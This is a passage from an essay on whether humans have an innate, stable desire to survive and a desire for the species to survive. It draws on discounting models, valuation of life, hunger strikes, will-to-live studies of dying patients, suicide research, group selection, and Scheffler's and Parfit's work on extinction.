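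Passengers who travelled in groups were less likely to survive than those who travelled alone. Some may have lost time looking for their husbands or children, as we would expect if they put their families first, but groups also move more slowly. On the Titanic, by contrast, women with children had the highest survival rate (Frey, Savage and Torgler, *Behavior under Extreme Conditions*), presumably because the officers let them board the lifeboats first.

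People often help strangers when they have less to lose. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* cites research that found helping others was by far the main response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, despite news reports of widespread disorder. Someone who gives up a lifeboat seat may die, which is a much greater loss than a meal shared after a flood. If that difference explains why people behaved differently, the shipwrecks suggest that self-preservation usually outweighs politeness to strangers. We can't tell from the shipwrecks whether the survivors wanted to live or were only terrified of the water.

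### How a stronger desire can lose to a weaker one

A heart patient who lights a cigarette may want to live far more than he wants to smoke. The pleasure is immediate, while the illness may be years away, and people usually give less weight to things that are further off. Psychologists often describe this with a formula that James Mazur proposed in the 1980s after experiments with pigeons:

V = A/(1 + kD)

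A is how much something would be worth to a person if he could have it at once. D is the delay before he gets it, k is how steeply he discounts delayed rewards, and V is how much it is worth to him now. Suppose a smoker has a k of 2 a year, and A is 1 for a cigarette and 30 for good health in 20 years.

| When he considers the choice | Value of the cigarette | Value of health |
|---|---|---|
| When he could light the cigarette now | 1/(1 + 0) = 1 | 30/(1 + 2 × 20) = 0.73 |
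| A year earlier | 1/(1 + 2 × 1) = 0.33 | 30/(1 + 2 × 21) = 0.70 |

A year before he could smoke a cigarette, the smoker values his health about twice as much as the cigarette and may sincerely plan to quit. When he can light it immediately, he smokes. In this example, his preference changes about ten weeks before the cigarette is available. Apart from the effect of delay, he always values his health thirty times as much as a cigarette.

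Discounting doesn't always cause such reversals. Economists often assume that a good loses the same percentage of its value for every year of delay. If the smoker discounted by 20% a year, the cigarette would be worth 1 to him now and his health 0.35. Judged a year in advance, the cigarette would be worth 0.80 and his health 0.28. The cigarette would be worth more by the same ratio both times, so he would never plan to quit for the sake of his health.

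Many smokers plan to quit, and some will risk their own money to make themselves do it. In 2010 Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman reported an experiment in the Philippines in which a bank offered smokers a savings account. Smokers who opened one deposited their own money for six months and lost it all if a urine test then showed that they were still smoking. About 11% of smokers accepted. Offering the account raised the share of smokers who passed the test by about three percentage points. Those who signed up evidently wanted something that an observer couldn't have inferred from their smoking alone, perhaps a longer life, though some may have wanted to save money or please their families.

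People don't always foresee how they will feel. Ariely and Loewenstein asked unaroused men to predict what they would do when aroused, and the men's answers differed from those they gave when they were aroused. A man who foresees that he may not stop to fetch a condom can bring one with him, but another man who wants just as much to stay healthy may leave it at home because he is sure of his self-control.

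The formula shrinks a desire for anything 20 years away to a forty-first of its strength, whether the desire is to avoid death, to have money or to eat a good meal. A sceptic could fairly say that people give distant dangers little weight, but this doesn't make the desire to survive any less stable than the others. The formula also implies that the desire has its full strength when death is close; a smoker who learned that the cigarette in his hand contained cyanide, for example, would presumably put it down.

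### What people pay to reduce a risk of death

Governments that have to decide whether a safer road is worth building need to know how much people would give up for a lower risk of death. Suppose each of 100,000 drivers would pay $137 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13.7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life:

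$137 ÷ 0.00001 = $13.7 million

The US Department of Transportation uses this figure for 2024. The figure comes mainly from studies of how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs than for similar safe ones.

The $13.7 million figure applies only to small risks of death. Hardly anyone would accept that sum to die for certain, since they couldn't spend it. The figure does show that people will trade some risk of death for money, but their desire to survive can still be strong. Even crossing a road to buy bread carries some risk, so someone who put an infinite value on staying alive could never do it. For a typical full-time American worker, who earns about $60,000 a year, $13.7 million is more than 220 years' pay.

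What people will pay for safety also depends on how much money they have. The British government values preventing one death at a little over £2 million. The American figure is much higher, but British incomes are lower and the British figure comes from surveys rather than wages, so the gap doesn't show that the British have a weaker desire to live. Smith and Keeney (2005), in *Your Money or Your Life*, treat spending on safety and on everything else as a single decision, since a woman who spent nearly all her money on safety would have little left to enjoy in the extra years.

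Smoking seems inconsistent with the American figure of $13.7 million. If we spread that sum evenly over the 40 years a person might have left, each minute is worth about 65 cents. The 20 minutes of life lost to a cigarette are then worth $13, or $260 for a pack of 20, and few smokers would pay that. They may care much less about minutes they will lose decades from now, as the discounting formula suggests. Some may also care less about danger in general. Joni Hersch and Kip Viscusi found in 2001 that smokers tended to work in more dangerous jobs than non-smokers and received less extra pay for the danger.

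### Hunger strikes and the conflict argument

In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in the Maze prison near Belfast, after 46 to 73 days without food. They were demanding to be treated as political prisoners, and they could have eaten at any time. Their refusal to eat doesn't show that hunger isn't innate, and their deaths likewise don't show that humans lack an innate desire to survive.

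The conflict argument seems to prove too much. If a few cases of people giving up their lives for something else could show that humans have no inherited desire to survive, then hunger strikes would show that humans have no inherited hunger, and celibate priests would show that sexual desire isn't inherited. Almost every human motive sometimes gives way to another, so the same reasoning would rule out almost all inherited motives.

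Whether hunger prevails more often than the desire to survive, as a sceptic might argue, depends on which choices we count. People often endanger their lives, but most who smoke or overeat risk only a small part of a distant future, and dieters often resist hunger on a similarly small scale. Few people starve themselves to death, and few would eat a meal they knew would kill them within the hour.

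The sceptic's best answer is that we have evidence of hunger apart from what people choose. Newborn babies suck before they have learned anything about food, and researchers can make a well-fed mouse eat by activating its AgRP neurons. Hunger strikers also describe badly wanting to eat, at least in the first few days. So when a prisoner refuses a meal, we know that he is resisting a desire to eat. Nobody has found a comparable signal or group of brain cells for wanting to stay alive. We have to infer that desire largely from conduct, so conduct that seems to go against it is a more serious problem.

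This is a good answer, but it makes the conflict argument depend mainly on a separate argument, that the brain has no cells devoted to a desire to survive. That absence is evidence only against a desire that genes build directly, because a derived desire needs no cells of its own. For example, no part of the brain is devoted to wanting a university degree, yet plenty of students who drop out to be with someone they love did want one.

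The answer also leaves out conduct that is hard to explain without a desire to survive. The prisoners' threat depended on people believing, perhaps wrongly, that the prisoners would rather live. If the government had given in and the prisoners had started eating, hunger alone could have explained why. Hunger can't explain why a cancer patient accepts another round of chemotherapy that will make her sick for weeks. The physical discomfort gives her a strong reason to refuse, but she agrees because she believes the treatment may keep her alive.

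## What people say about wanting to live

Asking people repeatedly how much they want to live gives the most direct evidence of whether that desire is stable. For example, a doctor can ask a cancer patient today and again tomorrow. The answers are less useful for finding out where the desire comes from, because people often know what they want without knowing why.

### Asking dying patients twice a day

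Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, followed 168 cancer patients in palliative care in Canada. Twice a day for as long as they stayed, the patients marked their will to live on a line 100 millimetres long. They marked similar lines for pain, nausea, breathlessness, depression, anxiety and several other symptoms. A patient's typical change was under 10 mm, whether the researchers compared ratings 12 hours or 30 days apart. But her largest change was much greater:

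| Time between ratings | Largest change, averaged over patients |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 33.1 mm |
| 24 hours | 35.8 mm |
| 7 days | 48.8 mm |
| 30 days | 68.0 mm |

Chochinov and colleagues concluded that the will to live fluctuates substantially in dying patients. The largest changes exaggerate this, because anyone who gives dozens of ratings will probably give a few odd ones. Patients stayed for 22 days on average, long enough for about 44 ratings. If a patient's changes from one rating to the next are random and follow a bell curve, with half of them smaller than 8 mm, the largest will usually be just under 30 mm. So the 12-hour figure could be mostly noise. Chance can't so easily explain a change of 68 mm in a month, and some patients evidently did come to want to live much more or much less.

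Chochinov and Tataryn later grouped the same patients by how their ratings changed over time. Psychiatric News reports that 95 of them (58%) had a high will to live throughout, 19 a moderate one and five a low one. The will to live fell in 29 patients and rose in 16. Nearly three-quarters of these dying patients therefore stayed at about their starting level.

Most of these patients had lost their plans for the coming years. If they had wanted to live only for such plans, their will to live should have been low, but in most of them it was high. They may still have had plans for the near future, such as a grandchild's visit on Sunday. The sample may also have over-represented people who still wanted to live, since only 29% of the patients admitted took part and the rest were too ill or confused, or declined.

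Depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general well-being best predicted the will to live. In *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill*, a commentary on the study, Carver (1999) notes that anxiety and depression mattered more at first and breathlessness more as death approached. Patients whose will to live stayed low were about three times as breathless as the others. If the will to live were just the sum of bodily alarms such as breathlessness, we might expect breathless patients to report a stronger will to live.

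The study can't show that these symptoms weakened anyone's will to live, because nobody varied them experimentally. Psychiatric News' *Psychological Factors Outweigh Physical in Patients' Will to Live* (2005) reports that in another study of dying patients, the main factors in patients' will to live were hopelessness, a loss of dignity and distress at being a burden to others.

A person can want to live and want to die at the same time. *I live my own life* describes 119 nursing home residents with an average age of 88. On a ten-point scale, their will to live averaged 7.0 and their wish to die 3.3. Residents with more of one usually had less of the other (the correlation was −0.58), but 11 reported moderate or high levels of both. A resident might want to see her daughter again and also want her pain to end. Pain seems to affect whether centenarians want to live longer. In *To Live or Die*,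 half of those who didn't want to live longer were often or always in pain, compared with 23% of those who did.

### Trading time for health

Researchers can also ask people how much of their remaining life they would give up to be healthy. In this method, the time trade-off, a patient might choose between a year in her current health and nine months in excellent health, each followed by death. The interviewer changes the number of months until the patient finds the two options equally good. If that happens at nine months, her current health has a value of 9/12, or 0.75.

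Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, asked 414 patients in four American medical centres how much time they would give up for excellent health. On average, patients valued a year in their current health as much as 9.7 months in excellent health. Only 31% described their quality of life as excellent or very good, but 69% would give up at most one month in 12 for excellent health. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, 41% would give up no time at all. At the other extreme, 6% would have preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current health.

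The patients' husbands, wives and children often misjudged how much the patients valued their current lives. One in five guessed too low by at least three months in 12. When asked again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up about two weeks less in a year than before. This suggests a fairly steady wish to live, though patients who died in the meantime might have changed their minds. The study also left out people in hospices and psychiatric wards, where more patients might have chosen a shorter life.

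Quality of life explained only about 8% of the variation in how much time patients would trade for better health (a correlation of 0.28). We would expect a closer link if people wanted to live only for the good things in their lives. However, a single rating may not capture what a person values, since a man with heart failure can rate his quality of life as poor and still enjoy his evenings with his wife. Joel Tsevat suggested that people adapt to illnesses they once thought unbearable.

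Some people may also refuse to trade years of life for better health because they object to bargaining with their lives. According to *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?*, research groups in five centres found that people who put more value on prolonging life traded fewer years. Being less willing to give up years is almost what it means to value a longer life, so the finding doesn't explain why those people value it.

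Views about imagined illness are less stable. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* describes 50 older people who judged states of poor health twice, between 5 and 16 months apart. Some people rated a state worse than death the first time and better than death the second. They were imagining most of these states, whereas Tsevat's patients were judging their own lives.

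### How long people want to live

When asked for their ideal lifespan, most adults choose one that is longer than average but still within the normal range. The 2013 survey in Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* found a median answer of 90 among Americans. Only 9% wanted to live past 100, and 14% chose 78 or less. In Pew's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025), the average answer from 8,750 adults was 13 years above American life expectancy at birth. Cash.Online's *Yougov-Studie* (2026) gives almost the same average for Germany, 91.2, provided people feel largely healthy.

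The similar American figures suggest that the population's answer is stable, although one is a median and the other an average. They don't show that any individual's answer is stable, because people who raise their ideal age can offset those who lower it.

People don't seem to choose how long they want to live just by adding a few years to their group's life expectancy. Pew Research Center found that Black Americans, whose life expectancy is 74, wanted to live to 95 on average, while Asian Americans, whose life expectancy is 85, wanted to live to 85. Men also wanted to live longer than women did, although men die younger on average.

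In *How Long Do You Want to Live?*, the journalist Duncan (2012) reports asking nearly 30,000 people that question at his talks. Their answers seem less enthusiastic. By a show of hands, about 60% chose 80 years, 30% chose 120 and almost 10% chose 150. Fewer than 1% wanted to live forever. But he offered no option between 80 and 120, so someone who wanted to live to 91 would probably have voted for 80.

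People who want to live may still name a limit, usually because they fear frailty. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, asked 1,000 people to choose between living to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. If only their mind or only their body would stay young, about 65% chose 85. If both would, only 20% chose 85, and 42% chose to live indefinitely.

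A second survey by the same team, with 1,500 people, found a smaller difference: 74% wanted to live to at least 120 if good health was guaranteed, and 57% did without the guarantee. Duncan had also asked his audiences to imagine a pill that halved the speed of ageing, and only about 10% switched to 150 years. Most of the others said they didn't want to be old and infirm for longer than necessary. His pill only postponed infirmity, whereas the guarantee in Donner and colleagues' surveys ruled it out.

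Health isn't the only reason people give. Bénin Web TV's *Sondage : vivre jusqu’à 150 ans ?* (2026) reports that 56% of 1,005 French adults would not want to live past 150 even in good health. Many of them feared overpopulation, which is a reason to think that long lives would be bad for the world, and someone can believe that while privately wanting one. (A publisher with a book on extreme longevity helped to commission the survey.)

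Some people may also be reluctant to say that they want more life than others get. In 2013, Pew Research Center found that 56% of Americans would refuse treatment that let them live to at least 120, but 68% thought most other people would accept it. In *A Philosopher's Case Against Death*, the philosopher Linden says that religions, philosophers and popular stories have long taught people to accept death. When his students told him they were content with a natural lifespan, he first suspected them of pretending, but later decided they meant it. If he is right, surveys may underestimate how much people would want to live if they had not been taught to accept death.

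Healthy people also seem more willing to give up years than people who are old and sick. In a survey of 1,000 adults, 64% said they would accept a shorter life if it spared them physical and mental decline (McKeever, 2026, *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*). Most of the patients over 80, who were already ill, would give up a month at most. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, but we would expect this gap if people discount distant years and don't foresee how well they will adapt. If a woman says at 35 that she wants to die at 85, her statement is therefore a poor guide to what she will want at 84.

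### Reminding people of death

Whether or not evolution could have produced the motive that terror management theory proposes, the theory's supporters have tried to detect it in experiments. In a typical experiment, as Hart describes it, half the participants answer two questions about their own death and the rest answer questions about something else, such as dental pain. Everyone then does a short unrelated task so that conscious thoughts of death can fade, because according to the theory, people turn to their culture only after that happens. Finally, the participants might judge a foreigner who has criticised their country.

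The theory makes three predictions:

- People who have thought about death will defend their culture and their self-esteem more strongly.
- People whose self-esteem has just had a boost will have less need to do so.
- An attack on people's beliefs or self-esteem will bring death closer to mind, so that they complete "coff--" as "coffin" rather than "coffee".

A 2010 review of 277 experiments found strong support for the first prediction. But in some studies, thinking about personal uncertainty or reading mismatched pairs of words such as "turn-frog" also made people defend their beliefs. In *Death Concerns and Other Adaptive Challenges*, Americans responded to thoughts of isolation but not of death, much as the Costa Ricans had.

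Hart sees no perfect control condition, because death threatens everything else a person cares about. A woman who thinks about dying also thinks about leaving her children and never finishing her work. Even a clear effect might therefore come from the thought of those losses rather than from a fear of no longer existing.

The effect itself is now in doubt. Seventeen laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment for Many Labs 4, which Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2022. Participants wrote about either their own death or watching television, then rated one essay that praised the United States and one that criticised it. Among the 1,550 participants, those who wrote about death did not favour the patriotic essay more than those who wrote about television. Using a procedure designed with advice from the original researchers made no difference.

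Armand Chatard and two colleagues objected that some laboratories had tested fewer people than the project's plan required. They found an effect when they analysed only the larger samples from laboratories that had used the expert advice. Julia Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data under many different rules for excluding people and laboratories, and most of their analyses favoured no effect.

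Selective publication could explain why so many earlier experiments had succeeded. Suppose the true difference between two groups of 44 people is 0.2 standard deviations. Only about 15% of experiments would find a statistically significant difference, and in those the difference would be at least 0.42, more than twice its true size. If journals mostly published those experiments, the effect would look large and reliable. In 2023 Simon Schindler and colleagues combined 64 results from experiments on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34. Several methods of correcting for selective reporting gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15.

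If these corrections are right, writing about death for a few minutes has little effect on people's opinions. That is a serious problem for terror management theory, but people could still fear death. A woman might write about dying, rate both essays as she would have anyway, and book a cancer screening the next morning. She clearly minds dying, but she responds by seeking medical care rather than by becoming more patriotic. She may also have been aware of death all along, so the reminder would add nothing.

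### Suicide and recovery from a crisis

According to the World Health Organization, about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or 1.1% of all deaths that year. In 2008 Matthew Nock and colleagues published surveys of nearly 85,000 adults in 17 countries, in which 9.2% said they had seriously thought about suicide at some time in their lives and 2.7% said they had attempted it. So a wish to die can be stronger than a wish to live. This is very different from smoking despite wanting to live, because the person isn't merely overlooking a small or distant risk.

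Most suicidal crises pass. In 2014 Robert Carroll and colleagues combined studies of people treated in hospital after harming themselves, not all of whom had wanted to die. About 1.6% died by suicide within a year and 3.9% within five years. In 1978 Richard Seiden followed up 515 people who had been stopped from killing themselves, typically 26 years earlier. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

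At 1.6% in a year, their risk is still more than a hundred times the world average, so people who have been through a crisis need continued care. Such care appears to help. In 2018 Barbara Stanley and colleagues reported on patients who had come to American emergency departments in a suicidal crisis. Those who made a plan with staff for coping with another crisis, and then received follow-up calls, were about half as likely to show suicidal behaviour in the next six months as patients at other hospitals who had the usual care.

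The follow-up figures cover only deaths, so some survivors may have gone on wishing to die for years. But if a suicidal crisis usually ended a person's desire to live permanently, we would expect far more of them to have died by suicide later. In most cases the crisis probably overwhelmed or suppressed a desire that later recovered. The desire wasn't fully stable, since it weakened greatly for a time, but it was more durable than an observer would have guessed during the crisis.

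In 2018, Humphrey argued that people in pain could choose death once they understood it. The psychotherapist C. A. Soper made a similar proposal that year in *The Evolution of Suicide*. Pain makes an animal want to escape, and a human adult is clever enough to think of death as a way out. Both traits are useful on their own, so selection couldn't remove either. Soper argues that it produced protections against suicide instead.

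He argues that some of these protections, such as love, religious faith and hopefulness, keep ordinary life from becoming unbearable, while others take effect in a crisis. Controversially, he includes depression among the crisis protections, arguing that it leaves people with too little energy to act. Depressed people are much more likely than others to die by suicide, which seems to contradict him. He can reply that fever is also common among people who die of infections, although it helps to fight them. To test his claim, researchers would need to compare equally distressed people with different levels of depression, but distress and depression are hard to measure separately.

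Soper also expects suicide to be nearly impossible to predict, because selection would already have produced a defence triggered by any reliable warning sign. In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues reviewed 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. This fits Soper's theory, but rare events are difficult to predict anyway, and most of the studies measured the same few broad factors.

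Even today's suicide rate would be high enough for natural selection to act on. Worldwide, it is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, which adds up to about 0.27% over the 30 years from age 15 to 45. A gene that prevented all those deaths would have an advantage slightly below 0.27%, because some of those people would already have had children. This is close to the 0.3% advantage that a gene would have needed to spread since the burial at Panga ya Saidi. Nobody knows the rate among early humans, but if Soper is right, it would have been much higher before the protections evolved.

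However, something can protect a person without being a desire to survive. If a father gets through a terrible winter because his children need him, his love for them protects him, and selection would favour that love whether or not he also valued his own life.

### What people can't report about their own desires

Researchers who measure the will to live sometimes assume they know where it comes from. *Social Support and Commitment to Life and Living* states that humans, like all mammals, are born with a strong instinct to survive, and treats the will to live as partly instinctive and partly psychological. Questionnaires can't test whether part of it is instinctive, because a woman who rates her will to live at 95 out of 100 would give the same answer whether she inherited the desire, worked out what she would lose by dying, or learned from her parents that life is precious.

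Asking someone why she wants to live helps only a little, because people can know what they want and be wrong about why. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Someone who says she wants to live for her grandchildren may likewise have thought of that reason only when a researcher asked.

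Studies of twins could provide better evidence. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in how much they wanted to live, genes would probably be part of the reason. To rule out the effects of genes for anxiety or depression, researchers would also have to compare people with similar moods and health. Even then, a genetic influence would not show that the desire is intrinsic, because a gene that made people fonder of their grandchildren could also make them want to live longer.

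## Whether people want the species to survive

A desire for the species to survive needs its own evidence, separate from the evidence that people want to survive themselves. A woman can want to live to 90 without caring whether any humans will be alive in the year 3000, and someone who is dying can care about that a great deal. Many people nonetheless assume that evolution gave us both desires.

C. S. Lewis attacked that assumption in *The Abolition of Man* (1944). The book defends traditional morality against an imagined opponent who wants to drop duties such as keeping promises and base ethics on an instinct to preserve the species. Lewis gave a moral reply and a psychological one, and either could be right without the other.

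His moral reply is that having an impulse doesn't settle whether one ought to follow it. Instincts also conflict, so people need some other standard to choose between them. Calling one instinct the "deepest" may only mean that it is strong or common. This reply would hold even if everyone had a powerful instinct to preserve the species.

The psychological reply is that people don't instinctively want the species to survive. Lewis found no such instinct in himself, although he enjoyed the novels of Olaf Stapledon, who imagined the next two billion years of human history. He also doubted that the people sitting opposite him on buses felt it. By an instinct he meant an impulse that most members of a species feel without reflection, and he thought that only people with a certain kind of education had ever had the idea of posterity. In his view, people's natural impulse is to protect their own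 children and grandchildren, and it weakens the further ahead they look, so parents who followed it would never put hypothetical descendants ahead of their own baby.

Lewis's only evidence was his own feelings and a guess about strangers, but it is plausible that concern for descendants fades with each generation. A mother can feed her child today but can do almost nothing for her great-grandchildren except through that child, so a separate concern for them would hardly have changed how many she had. This is a better explanation than the halving of relatedness with each generation, which matters in Hamilton's rule, because the number of descendants also grows. In a population of constant size, people have on average two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren, so the expected number of gene copies is the same each time (2 × 0.5, 4 × 0.25 and 8 × 0.125 all equal 1).

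Lewis denied only that the concern is instinctive. He accepted that people can come to care about posterity through reflection, and he thought they had a duty to. His position is therefore close to the claim that people acquire the desire for their own survival.

### Selection for the good of the species

Biologists once explained many traits by their benefit to the species. In 1962 Vero Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their breeding so that their population doesn't run out of food. George Williams replied in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that selection for the good of a group is possible but almost always too weak to matter.

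Suppose a gene makes its carriers have 1% fewer young, which leaves more food for everyone. Animals without the gene eat the extra food too, but still have their full number of young. In the same simple model as before, the gene would fall from 99% of copies to 1% in about 23,000 years. It could last only if species without it died out much more often. But a typical mammal species survives for about a million years, more than 40 times as long as the gene's decline would take.

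Williams suggested the ratio of males to females as a test. A few stags can father all the calves in a herd, so a herd would grow fastest if most of its members were female. But where males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so mothers of sons have more grandchildren. Selection on individuals therefore pushes the numbers back towards equality, and most species do produce about as many males as females.

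Defenders of multilevel selection, such as the biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober, think that Williams dismissed group selection too quickly. They accept that within any group, individuals who sacrifice to help others leave fewer offspring than those who don't. But helpers can still spread if groups with many helpers grow much faster. Suppose two villages have 100 people each, and each child takes after a single parent. Helping reduces a helper's own number of children by 0.1, and each helper gives everyone in the village an extra 0.01.

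| | Village A | Village B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Children per helper | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Children per other villager | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Helpers in the next generation | 104 of 132 (79%) | 14 of 78 (18%) |

Helpers become a smaller share of each village, but their share across both combined rises from 50% to 56%. For this to continue, the villages have to keep differing in their share of helpers, for example because helpers prefer to live with other helpers. Wilson and others think a similar process explains why some parasitic wasps have many more daughters than sons.

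Even if they are right, an inherited desire for the species to survive isn't much more likely. Helpers gained because village B did worse, whereas a trait that benefits every human equally gives its carriers no advantage over anyone. Competition between groups would more readily produce loyalty to one's own group, and perhaps hostility to others, so a person willing to die for their tribe might be glad if another tribe disappeared. In 2007 the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles published simulations in which this loyalty and hostility evolved together.

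It is also harder to want to preserve the species than one's own life. People see others die, but nobody has seen humanity go extinct. An ancestor who knew a few hundred people could have done nothing about an asteroid, so wanting humanity to survive would not have saved anyone. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) traces the secular idea that humans might die out for good back only to the Enlightenment. That was about ten generations ago. For a gene variant to rise from 1% to 99% frequency in that time, its carriers would have to leave about two and a half times as many children as everyone else. The developmental version of the concept argument is also at least as strong here, since children usually learn what a species is from adults.

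Our ancestors saw families and bands die out. If people inherit some attachment to their own group, they could extend it to all of humanity once they have the idea. Their concern would then be partly inherited, although they would have learned to direct it at humanity as a whole.

### If humanity ended soon after one's own death

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks people depend on humanity's survival much more than they realise. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death, since he doesn't believe that people live on after they die. He asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after they die.

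Few people would be indifferent to learning that humanity would soon die out, and many would lose interest in what they had been doing. A cancer researcher might stop working, because a cure may be decades away and would then help patients only briefly. A novelist would lose her future readers, and people who had kept up a tradition would know that it was about to end.

The asteroid would also kill everyone the reader loves, so Scheffler turns to a case in which nobody dies early. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), no baby has been born for more than 25 years, and the last generation is growing old. Suicide has increased, and people are so apathetic that the government opens pornography shops to keep them interested in sex. Scheffler himself conjectures only that people in such a world would see less point in many activities and care less about them. He thinks they would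 still want relief from severe pain, and that their friendships would probably still matter a good deal.

He then argues that although everyone now alive will die, hardly anyone gives up their work because of it. Universal infertility wouldn't shorten anyone's life and would only mean that certain strangers never came to exist. If that would demoralise people more than the certainty of their own deaths does, then in one respect the existence of those strangers matters more to them than their own survival.

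Scheffler considers some simpler explanations. One is that the youngest people would have nobody to look after them in old age, but he thinks they would find the situation catastrophic even if robots could do it. Another is that people in the novel grew up expecting humanity to continue, so they might be reacting to a disappointment. He thinks a generation who had always known they were the last would lack confidence in their activities from the start. He admits that these are guesses, and a reader who guesses differently has little reason to accept the conjecture.

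His claim is also narrower than it may sound. He says that people rely more on humanity's survival than on their own to find things worthwhile, which doesn't mean that they would do more to bring it about. He says he would choose without hesitation to die sooner rather than live longer as the only human on earth, but he warns against taking this as evidence of hidden altruism. Even someone who cared nothing about the species would find the prospect of a life without any other people miserable.

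Hardly anyone is troubled by the thought that humanity will have died out in a few billion years. Scheffler suggests that people don't know how to think about such long periods. Lewis's fading impulse would explain this lack of concern equally well. In either case, people seem to need humanity to continue for a good while after they die, which is a weaker desire than wanting the species to last.

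### Needing something and caring about it

A review in Boston Review objects that something can be necessary for everything a person values without mattering more to her than those things. Nothing would matter to anyone without the Big Bang, but parents don't care more about it than about their children. Scheffler had discussed a similar point about oxygen, and replied that people also care about humanity's future in its own right, and that while a lack of oxygen would simply kill them, they would regard humanity's end as a reason to think less of their projects.

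Given that reply, it matters how much people care about future strangers in their own right, and the review suggests comparing this directly with how much they care about the people they love. Suppose a bomb will destroy a prison in an hour, with everyone you love inside. If you save them, they will live out their natural lives, but a machine will wipe out humanity after the last of them dies. Someone who saves them cares more about them than about the species. The comparison is still uneven, because the future strangers would greatly outnumber the prisoners. The reviewer tries to correct for this by imagining a beloved tribe that makes up half of humanity, but admits to having no idea what to choose in that case.

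The objection counts against Scheffler's comparison but not against his point about dependence. The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, observed that such dependence gives each person a self-regarding reason to want humanity to continue. A cancer researcher would want future patients to exist partly because her own work would otherwise seem futile. This desire for the species to survive is derived from her other aims, much as a person with plans for next year wants to live long enough to carry them out.

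How widespread this desire is depends on how many activities would lose their point. Frankfurt thought that people would carry on with whatever they value for its own sake, such as music. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, also argues that value and meaning could survive in both of Scheffler's scenarios. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, offers a different defence. He thinks people have reason to care about future humanity because they are attached to it, whether or not they contribute to it. Someone with that attachment could have an intrinsic desire for humanity to continue, which she would keep after retiring from the laboratory.

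Some people may want humanity to continue because they expect their own existence to end at death. PsyPost reports a study in which people who believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to end-of-the-world scenarios. Scheffler had suggested that belief in a personal afterlife might make people too ready to accept the disappearance of human life. But the study found only a correlation, and some believers may accept the end of the world because their religion predicts it.

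### What people say about extinction

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between the first two was greater than the difference between the last two. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was greater, because only extinction would destroy humanity's entire future.

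Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using slightly different outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Those participants then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

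Other groups answered altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. In the last, this future would be free of war, crime and depression.

| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants who found extinction uniquely bad |
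|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit had predicted the majority's answer correctly. The one altered version whose effect could easily have been chance was sterility among the Americans.

However, a person could care enormously about the species and still give the majority's answer to the original question. In a world of eight billion people, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who adds up the harm would find the second step worse only if the loss of humanity's future seemed worse to her than another 4.8 billion deaths.

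More people found extinction uniquely bad when asked about zebras than when asked about humans, and they can hardly have inherited a special desire for zebras to survive. Schubert and colleagues think that participants felt less for the individual zebras, so the loss of the species stood out more. People therefore seem able to care about the extinction of any species they have learned about.

A few sentences about the long term more than doubled the proportion in both countries. If the original participants had already been thinking about humanity's future, the reminder should have made little difference. This fits Lewis's suspicion that people seldom think about posterity, but it also shows that many care once reminded. The promise of a very good future had a still larger effect, which suggests that people care about how well future people live as well as whether the species lasts.

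Schubert and colleagues also questioned people who named reducing threats to humanity's future as their most important cause. Among the 28 who answered the original version, without such prompting, and gave the usual ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad.

### A priority below law and order

Coleman and colleagues surveyed Americans and Chinese adults between 2022 and 2024. In each of three samples, 66–70% said it would be bad if humanity went extinct within the next 100 years, and 7–9% said it would be good. The rest said it would be neither. Of the reasons listed for why it would be bad, participants agreed most with the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died.

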